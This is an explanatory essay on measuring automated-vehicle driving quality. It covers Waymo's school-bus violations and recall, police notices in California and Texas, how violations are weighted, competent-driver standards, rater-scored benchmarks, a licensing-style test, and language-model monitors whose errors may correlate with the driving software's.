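School districts did much of the counting. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, and the district reported them to the police. By late November it had documented 19. In one, a Waymo passed while a student was "still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's total reached 23 by late January 2026 and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May.

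Waymo also tracked this violation. Its engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. The measure therefore showed a problem even though no car had hit anyone.

In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 related citations. It had already updated its cars, between 5 and 17 November, to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way.

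Austin's schools lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars, but an official said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were running, and the company refused. A Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March 2026.

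On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

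Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than people do. It says human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 of these violations a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of times each group came upon a stopped bus.

Waymo mentions "thousands" of school bus encounters a week nationwide. At 2,000 a week, its 12 citations over about seven weeks in autumn 2025 would be about one per 1,200 encounters. The true violation rate could be much higher, because many buses have no camera and not every recording leads to a citation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo how often each of its vehicles has encountered a stopped school bus, which would give a much better denominator.

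### A remote assistant's wrong answer

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way and a turning lane. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software was right to stop, but a person then gave it the wrong answer.

The Waymo then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee who can advise the car but doesn't steer it. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the investigation is still open.

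Six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, so five human drivers made the same mistake or didn't care. Three had passed before the Waymo sent its question, and a fourth passed before the assistant answered. The NTSB doesn't say whether these vehicles influenced the assistant.

An automated check would not flag this drive if it accepted a remote assistant's answer as an excuse, as it might a police officer's signal. The record would show that the assistant answered and that the car acted on the answer as it was supposed to. The cameras on the bus showed the violation because they didn't depend on Waymo's staff or software.

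### Notices in California and tickets in Texas

Late in 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and reported the problem to a company representative, but couldn't write a ticket. The department explained in a post quoted by Popular Science that its citation books had no box for "robot".

Since 1 July 2026, California police who observe an alleged traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle have been able to issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration papers, give it to a company representative or send it later. The company must forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving appeared to endanger others, according to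 the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The notice carries no fine or licence points. The DMV investigates and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. It can do the same to a company that fails to forward a notice on time.

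The DMV doesn't seem to have published a count of the first notices, so we don't yet know how often police use them. The new rules also let the department limit where a company's cars may drive. Its November ban on Waymo's freeway driving will last until the company shows it has corrected the faults, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

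Under Texas's traffic code, the vehicle's owner or the permit holder is liable for a traffic violation when an automated driving system is active, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Police therefore have someone to cite. The state can also restrict, suspend or withdraw a company's permit. The main difference from California is that a single violation in Texas can lead to an ordinary traffic case, while in California it goes on the company's file.

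A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a company as large as Waymo, so California's threat to its permit is probably the stronger deterrent, if the DMV follows through. The advantage of the Texas approach is that a violation has a definite consequence even if the regulator does nothing.

### Violations that nobody sees

Both approaches usually need a witness. If the Phoenix wrong-lane drive had happened in California after July 2026, the officer could have left a notice in the car. But the empty road has no officer, no bus with a camera and no other driver to film the car.

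San Francisco officials raised a similar problem about robotaxis that stop unexpectedly. In comments reproduced in a California State Assembly paper, they said the reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, partly because few people are out late at night to notice them. Wrong-way driving is probably even harder to notice, because the car passes any given house in a second or two, while a stopped car stays in place for a while.

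California also requires companies to report crashes, mileage, cars that get stuck and, during testing, hard braking. The California DMV counts braking as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. The empty-road car never brakes, so its drive would appear in the state's data only as 150 metres of mileage.

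The remaining evidence is the car's own log, which should contain the position, heading and video needed to run the check. But the company holds the log and may never search it. Zoox found its 62 line crossings by searching this kind of data. The DMV can now demand information about traffic violations and risky behaviour from a manufacturer, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech, though it first needs some reason to ask.

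Routine checking need not be expensive. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA. Suppose a check flagged one possible violation every 1,000 miles, an invented rate, and a person needed two minutes to review each video. Reviewing the 2,000 videos would take about 67 hours a week, or roughly two full-time jobs. A crude check could flag ten times as many, but a company with thousands of cars could still afford to review them.

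A harder problem is trusting companies' counts, because a company that finds more violations looks worse than one that doesn't search. A regulator could reduce the incentive not to search by requiring every company to run the same check, and by testing that check on a random sample of raw logs.

### Parking tickets and wrong-way drives

One possible objection to counting broken rules is that most violations are trivial. Waymo received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8300 parking tickets*. A single total of all its violations there would consist mostly of parking violations.

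In Austin, for example, such a total could be misleading. Dnistran reports in *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* that Waymo has paid 83 parking citations there since 2024. By January 2026, the school district had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Halving the parking tickets would lower the combined total more than eliminating the illegal school bus passes would (by about 41 rather than 23).

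The obvious reply is to give serious violations more weight. If a parking ticket counts as 1 and passing a school bus as 100, the buses make up about 97% of Austin's total. But the choice of weights can decide which company looks safer. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Parking violations | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong-lane drives | 1 | 3 |
| Total if a wrong-lane drive counts as 10 | 110 | 50 |
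| Total if a wrong-lane drive counts as 100 | 200 | 320 |

Fleet A looks better than fleet B only if a wrong-lane drive counts for more than 40 parking violations. Most people would probably choose a weight well above 40, but nobody can measure the correct one.

A regulator could rank violations by gravity instead of adding them up, comparing fleets on the gravest first and on lesser ones only to break a tie. This works well for parking violations, since having fewer of them should never make up for driving on the wrong side of the road. When violations are similarly grave, ranking works badly. If running a red light ranked just below driving on the wrong side of the road, one extra case of wrong-side driving would outweigh any number of red lights run.

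Violations of the same rule can also differ in how dangerous they are. A car that cuts a corner and spends four seconds partly over the line breaks the same rule as one that drives 150 metres down the opposing lane. California's box for priority review separates such cases roughly, by letting an officer judge the danger on the spot. A log could separate them more finely by recording the car's speed, how far it went and how much of the road ahead it could see.

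Automated cars also have to rank traffic rules. Waymo's software had a reason to stay behind the school bus and a reason to get out of its way, and it gave priority to the wrong one. Counting violations of each rule separately would have exposed that mistake, while adding them all together could have hidden it among parking violations. Regulators could publish wrong-lane drives per million miles and illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses without needing a single total, and leave parking violations to parking enforcement officers.

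## Judging driving against what a competent driver would do

A count of broken rules includes only written rules. Czarnecki points out that traffic rules describe routine driving well but can't cover every rare situation, such as a collapsed bridge or a dump truck heading for an overpass with its bucket raised. Even Czarnecki's catalogue of more than 300 road hazards is bound to have gaps, and it deals with hazards outside the car, not the car's own choice of lane.

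An alternative is to ask what a competent driver would have done in the same situation. This is easy to answer for the empty road, where any competent driver would keep right, but turning the answer into a score is harder.

### The reasonable driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose a new legal category, the "computer driver", which would let courts decide whether software drove negligently, as they already do for people. On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), Koopman adds that the manufacturer should be responsible for any negligence, and that the software should be compared with a "reasonable driver" rather than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting.

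Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, define negligence as taking less care than a person of ordinary prudence would take in the same circumstances. In US law, breaking a traffic law without an excuse generally counts as negligence in itself. A good record is no defence; as they put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They doubt that the public would accept a fleet that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% if the remaining deaths all came from its cars rolling through stop signs.

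The car on the empty road breaks a traffic law without an excuse, such as having to go round a double-parked lorry, so its driving falls below the reasonable-driver standard. But a negligence claim normally needs a victim, and this drive has none. Koopman and Widen also recommend keeping down the rate of crashes caused by negligent driving, and a 150-metre drive that hits nobody doesn't raise that rate. Used this way, the standard helps decide who pays after a collision but, like a crash rate, misses bad driving that causes no crash.

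*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) closes most of this gap by arguing that a system is safe if it satisfies a set of constraints, of which low risk is only one. Koopman and Widen give the example of a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it determines that the junction is clear. They say people would probably still see an unreasonable risk in a machine programmed to break the law, even if a study showed that this prevented rear-end collisions. Tesla had to recall software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

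A clear junction and a clear opposing lane raise the same issue. If one of the constraints is "stay out of the opposing lane unless something justifies entering it", the empty-road car violates it whether or not anyone is coming. The paper also mentions an open lane that a robotaxi should stay out of because the lanes beside it have "road closed" signs, much like what happened to Waymo on the freeways. Somebody still has to write the constraints, so the approach brings back some of the difficulty of writing rules.

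### Waymo's account of good driving

Waymo calls good driving "Drivership". *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Waymo staff, distinguishes what people expect drivers to do from what they think drivers ought to do. The two differ a lot for speeding, since people expect some drivers to speed but few think they should. Another kind of expectation covers behaviour that could improve the roads but isn't yet the norm.

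Drivership is based mainly on what drivers ought to do, provided that society broadly agrees on it and it is technically feasible. In the paper's example of feasibility, an average car needs 132 feet (40 metres) to stop from 60 mph, so requiring it to stop within 75 feet would be unreasonable, 125 feet would be feasible, and 175 feet would be too lenient.

Keeping right on an empty road easily meets the standard of what a competent driver would do. Nearly everyone does it, nearly everyone thinks drivers should, and it needs no special technology. The paper also builds on "roadmanship", an older idea about whether a vehicle plays well with others "even if others are not around". It cites ISO 39003, an international standard on ethics in automated driving, under which a vehicle with no others nearby should still be ready for one to appear suddenly.

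Waymo's definition of good driving covers the wrong-lane drive, but its best-known model of a good driver is much narrower. *Introducing Drivership a new framework for good driving* (2025) describes NIEON, a numerical model of how well an unimpaired person with their eyes on a conflict would avoid a collision. NIEON doesn't cover the wrong-lane drive because the empty road contains no conflict.

A developer may measure more than crashes. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company evaluates its driving software on avoiding crashes, completing trips and following the applicable driving rules. A car that breaks those rules on an empty road can do well on the first two measures but fails the third.

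### Is "competent" too vague, or too human?

Critics can fairly say that nobody has clearly defined a competent driver. The research that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues review describes good drivers as confident, courteous, assertive, patient and fuel-efficient. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes two mathematical models of how a good driver reacts. When researchers compared these models with recordings of people avoiding collisions, one generally reacted later than the people and the other reacted earlier.

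But drivers who disagree about when to brake may still agree about which side of the road to use. Suppose 100 licensed drivers watch a video of the empty-road drive, and 98 say the car should move back to the right. The standard is clear in that case, even if it is hard to define in general. If the same people watched the San Francisco Waymo pass the unicyclists, they might disagree about how many seconds in the opposing lane were reasonable. A tester could count a near-unanimous objection as a failure and record a split vote as undecided.

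Another objection is that it is unfair to hold an automated car to a human standard. A car with sensors on every side may detect that the opposing lane is clear for 200 metres, so a rule made for human eyesight could be needlessly strict. Koopman and Widen answer that a manufacturer who finds a traffic law too restrictive should lobby to change it, not ignore it. Also, an oncoming driver beyond the sensors' range still relies on that lane being free, whatever sensors the car has.

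Others think the human standard is too easy. *Ten Times Safer*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, notes that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "competent and careful" driver as its benchmark, much like the UN regulations approved in June 2026, and that human driving led to more than 40,000 deaths in 2023. It proposes that automated cars be about ten times safer than human drivers overall and no worse than them in any particular set of conditions. The death toll is a better argument against using the average driver as the benchmark than against using a competent and careful one, since many of those deaths involved driving that was neither competent nor careful. A tenfold target measured in crashes would also miss failures on an empty road that don't cause a crash.

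A competent driver can be a stricter standard than a merely attentive one. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies Koopman's version of this standard to the Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Under that standard, whether the car was cautious enough for a chaotic school drop-off matters more than how fast it reacted. How the car was driving before anything happened is also what matters on the empty road, where reaction time is irrelevant.

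### How human raters score a path

Human judgement can also go directly into a benchmark. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare situations such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. Its "rater feedback score" compares a model's planned path with paths that trained people have marked:

1. A rater watches the recording and picks the moment when an important driving decision becomes necessary.
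2. An existing machine-learning model proposes up to 64 paths from that moment. Software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
3. The rater chooses three, at least one of which must be good driving. The screen shows the camera images, the map, the other road users and what those road users did next.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. Several faults together can cost more.
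5. Software compares the model's path with the three marked ones after three seconds and after five.

If the model's path is close enough to a marked path, it gets that path's mark. At 11 metres per second or more, "close enough" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At lower speeds the limits shrink, down to half. Beyond them, the score is

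mark × 0.1^(*e* − 1)

where *e* is the error divided by its limit, using whichever direction is worse. The software takes the best result from the three marked paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

In the road example, suppose the car starts in the correct lane at 15 metres per second, and raters gave a score of 10 to a path that stays in that lane.

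| Model's planned path | After 3 s | After 5 s | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the right-hand lane | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Drifts left by 1 metre, then 1.8 metres | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moves 3.6 metres left into the opposing lane, where raters marked no path | 0.03 | 1 | 4 |
| Does the same, and raters marked a matching path as illegal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Does the same, and raters marked it as illegal and unsafe | 6 | 6 | 6 |

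A wrong-lane path loses marks, but not always many. If raters considered it illegal but not unsafe, it would get 8. Poutine, the best of the models Xu and colleagues describe, averages slightly less, 7.986, over the whole test. Raters might well hesitate to call the path unsafe, because they can see that nobody came the other way. Even if they marked it down as both illegal and unsafe, it would get 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

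The score also has two odd features. A wrong-lane path scores higher if raters saw it and marked it down than if they never saw it. A car whose centre ends up directly over the double yellow line can still score 10, because the tolerance after five seconds is exactly half the lane's width.

As with NAVSIM, an average can hide a few bad drives. If a model that normally scored 8 took the opposing lane in 15 of the 1,505 test scenes and scored 4 in each, its average would fall by 0.04, roughly the gap between two neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

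The empty road probably wouldn't be among the scenes anyway. In a trial of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic filters and then people kept only about 0.03%, based on features like roadworks, animals and vehicles cutting in. A car alone on a quiet road has none of these.

Xu and colleagues also report that Poutine's training used the rater score as the reward. This should discourage full moves into the opposing lane more than the original NAVSIM score did, since even the mildest such move loses 2 points, but it would not discourage drifting onto the line.

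### Fourteen tests of basic competence

Human drivers have to pass a test before they drive alone, and researchers at the University of Michigan have tried to design something similar for automated cars. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe an early version, called the "Driver Licensing Test", in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that testers should check ordinary skills as well as rare emergencies, and cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

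In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published results from the revised test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They created 783 simulated cases covering 14 skills and ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, through each case three times. To pass a skill, the car had to get through every run of every case for that skill without a collision. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills.

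| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Get past a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle that enters the car's lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% | Fail |

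The pass mark is strict about collisions, since seven in 273 left-turn runs were enough to fail, but it allows any driving that doesn't end in one. Liu and colleagues also grade each run from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative", though these grades don't affect whether the car passes.

The 14 skills do not include keeping to the correct side of the road. One test has a vehicle in the wrong lane, but it is the oncoming vehicle, not the one being tested. Only the traffic-light test has no other road user. Liu and colleagues call it their only example of checking compliance with traffic law, and they recommend adding more.

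A car could pass even while doing what the empty-road car does. The test with the partly blocked lane ends when a collision is no longer possible. If the next lane were for oncoming traffic, a car that went round the stopped vehicle and stayed in that lane would still pass, although a driving examiner would stop a learner's test for doing the same.

Liu and colleagues also left out "trivial" cases, in which the car hardly has to react, because they are too easy. As in NAVSIM, leaving them out makes the remaining cases less likely to include a lone car on a straight road.

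A second part of the assessment put Autoware in simulated town traffic for about 3,500 laps. It crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 for human drivers. It also made a mistake that wouldn't appear in a crash count. Its prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account, so when the car had a green light to turn left, it stopped and blocked the junction because it predicted that a driver facing a red light would keep going. Autoware received the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of finding them with its sensors, so the tests couldn't show whether it would misread a scene.

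### Asking a language model whether the driving makes sense

Raters and examiners can't sit in every car, but a second program, called a monitor, can watch the driving and raise an alarm. Elhafsi and colleagues, who studied the stop signs on billboards, built an early monitor that uses a language model. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and the monitor prompts the language model to check whether anything on the list could make the car behave unsafely. This method suits the billboard case because the unusual thing is an object, which the detector can list. On the empty road, the list would contain little more than a road and some painted lines, so there would be nothing for the language model to flag.

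Adejumo and colleagues instead judge the scene together with the car's action. On the empty road, a monitor based on this idea could work as follows:

1. Once a second, take the front camera's picture and a short description of the action, such as "continuing straight in this lane at 15 metres per second".
2. Give both to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, and tell it which country the car is in.
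3. Ask whether a competent driver would do this here, and why.
4. If the answer is no, check the lane's direction on the map, ask the driving system for a new plan, or alert a remote assistant.

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of wrong-lane drives, wrongly flags one in a thousand pictures of correct driving, and takes two seconds to return a result. These invented figures illustrate how detection rate, false alarm rate and delay interact.

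The delay is acceptable on the empty road, where the monitor's first answer arrives within three seconds, after the car has covered at most 45 of the 150 metres. A monitor this slow can shorten a drive in the wrong lane but probably not prevent one, since a car can reach the line in under a second.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If a fleet makes one wrong-lane drive per million miles and averages 20 mph, the monitor checks 180 million pictures for each real case and raises about 180,000 false alarms. A car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but successive pictures look nearly the same, so a model that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the next. The alarm is more useful as a trigger for a second check that takes little computation, such as the comparison with the map.

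*WaymoQA* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well these models understand traffic. It contains 35,000 questions and answers about scenes from the same Waymo dataset that the raters marked. The test questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

| | Questions on images | Questions on video |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 67.4% | 72.6% |
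| LLaVA-OneVision, before extra training | 58.6% | 59.2% |

GPT 5.2 scored 61.6% on video of dangerous moments, compared with 79.1% on video of normal driving. Newer models would probably do better. Training on the dataset's own questions also helps, and brought LLaVA-OneVision, a much smaller model, to 68.3% on images.

In one example, a car crosses the centre line to avoid a parked motorcycle and then has to return before it meets an oncoming vehicle. A model could get this right by detecting the vehicle, without having learned that it should not stay in the opposing lane.

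No published test seems to report how often a model recognises, from camera images alone, that a car is on the wrong side of an empty road. Yu and colleagues group their results into broad categories such as perception and planning, so a high score in one of them wouldn't show how often a model recognises this error. *DriveJudge* includes an instruction to its model about which side the yellow line should be on, but that isn't evidence that the model follows it.

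A basic test would be easy to make. If a tester mirrors a photograph taken from the correct lane of an empty US road, the yellow line moves to the car's right and the car appears to be in the left-hand lane, as in the empty-road example. The tester could exclude photographs with readable signs, show a model 500 originals and 500 mirrored copies, and ask whether the car is in the correct lane. A model that guessed would get about half right. Photographs taken from real opposing lanes would be better because they would also show the backs of signs and parked cars facing the camera.

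### Common-sense rules that correct the camera

Written rules can do some of this reasoning without a language model. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, added a layer of logic to a simulated car's vision software. It imitates a driver who can't see the traffic light but notices that everyone else has stopped:

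1. The vision software finds nearby vehicles, lanes and junctions, and classifies what each vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes.
2. The program looks for groups of at least two vehicles doing the same thing near each other within a 20-second window.
3. Logical rules look for an explanation. If a group is crossing in front of the car at a junction, for instance, the car's own light is probably red.
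4. If the vision software disagrees, the program goes with the rules.

In one experiment the researchers added noise to the traffic-light detector and used the rules only when the detector was unusually uncertain.

| Simulated town | Red lights detected, without and with rules | Reports of a red light that were false, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 61% and 99% | 6% and 4% |
| Town 2 | 58% and 82% | 2% and 2% |
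| Town 3 | 42% and 77% | 4% and 2% |
| Town 5 | 79% and 94% | 0% and 0% |

This is a large improvement, with no rise in false reports. The rules did less well with animals on the road, which were absent from the vision software's training data. The software detected none of them by itself and about 30% with the rules.

The rules scored 100% in a separate test with stopped vehicles, but that figure means little. Every frame contained an obstruction, and the surrounding cars always changed lanes to avoid it, so a false alarm was impossible.

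Kimbrell and colleagues don't give a delay in seconds, but the method has to wait for other drivers to act. In one experiment, they left out the first few frames after a light turned green so that a pattern could form.

These rules depend on other drivers, so they don't apply on the empty road. It would be easy to add a rule that the car is on the wrong side if the yellow line is on its right, unless it is passing an obstruction. But that rule would never apply, because the vision software reduces the scene to vehicles, drivable surface, lane markings and everything else, and doesn't pass on the colour of the lines.

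### When the monitor makes the same mistake

A monitor is most useful if it fails on different occasions from the software it checks. Suppose a driving model enters the opposing lane once every million miles, and a monitor misses 10% of wrong-lane drives in testing. If the two programs' mistakes are unrelated, the monitor misses one wrong-lane drive every 10 million miles. But if whatever misled the driving model also misleads the monitor, it might miss 80% of the model's wrong-lane drives, or one every 1.25 million miles.

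A driving model and its monitor will probably share some blind spots. Three of the driving models that Xu and colleagues compare, including Poutine, build on the same general-purpose model, Qwen2.5, and a developer could choose it for the monitor too. The three got noticeably different scores after different training, so a common starting point doesn't make models identical. But if the driving model and the monitor had both learned the shortcut of staying between two lines, neither would detect a problem with the empty-road drive. Developers also often mirror training images at random for variety, which could train both models to ignore the difference between left and right.

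The logic rules are only partly independent of the vision software. They don't use its reading of the traffic light, but they rely on it for everything else, including the positions of other vehicles. Koopman and Widen warn that a mistake shared by driver and monitor could also affect a whole fleet at once.

A monitor's detection rate on randomly chosen scenes is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it gives. A better test uses the driving model's own mistakes. Zoox, for example, could run a new monitor on the recordings of its 62 unnecessary line crossings and count how many the monitor catches.

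It also helps to give the monitor information the driving software doesn't rely on, such as camera images if the software relies on a map, or a map and a separate position estimate if the software relies on cameras.
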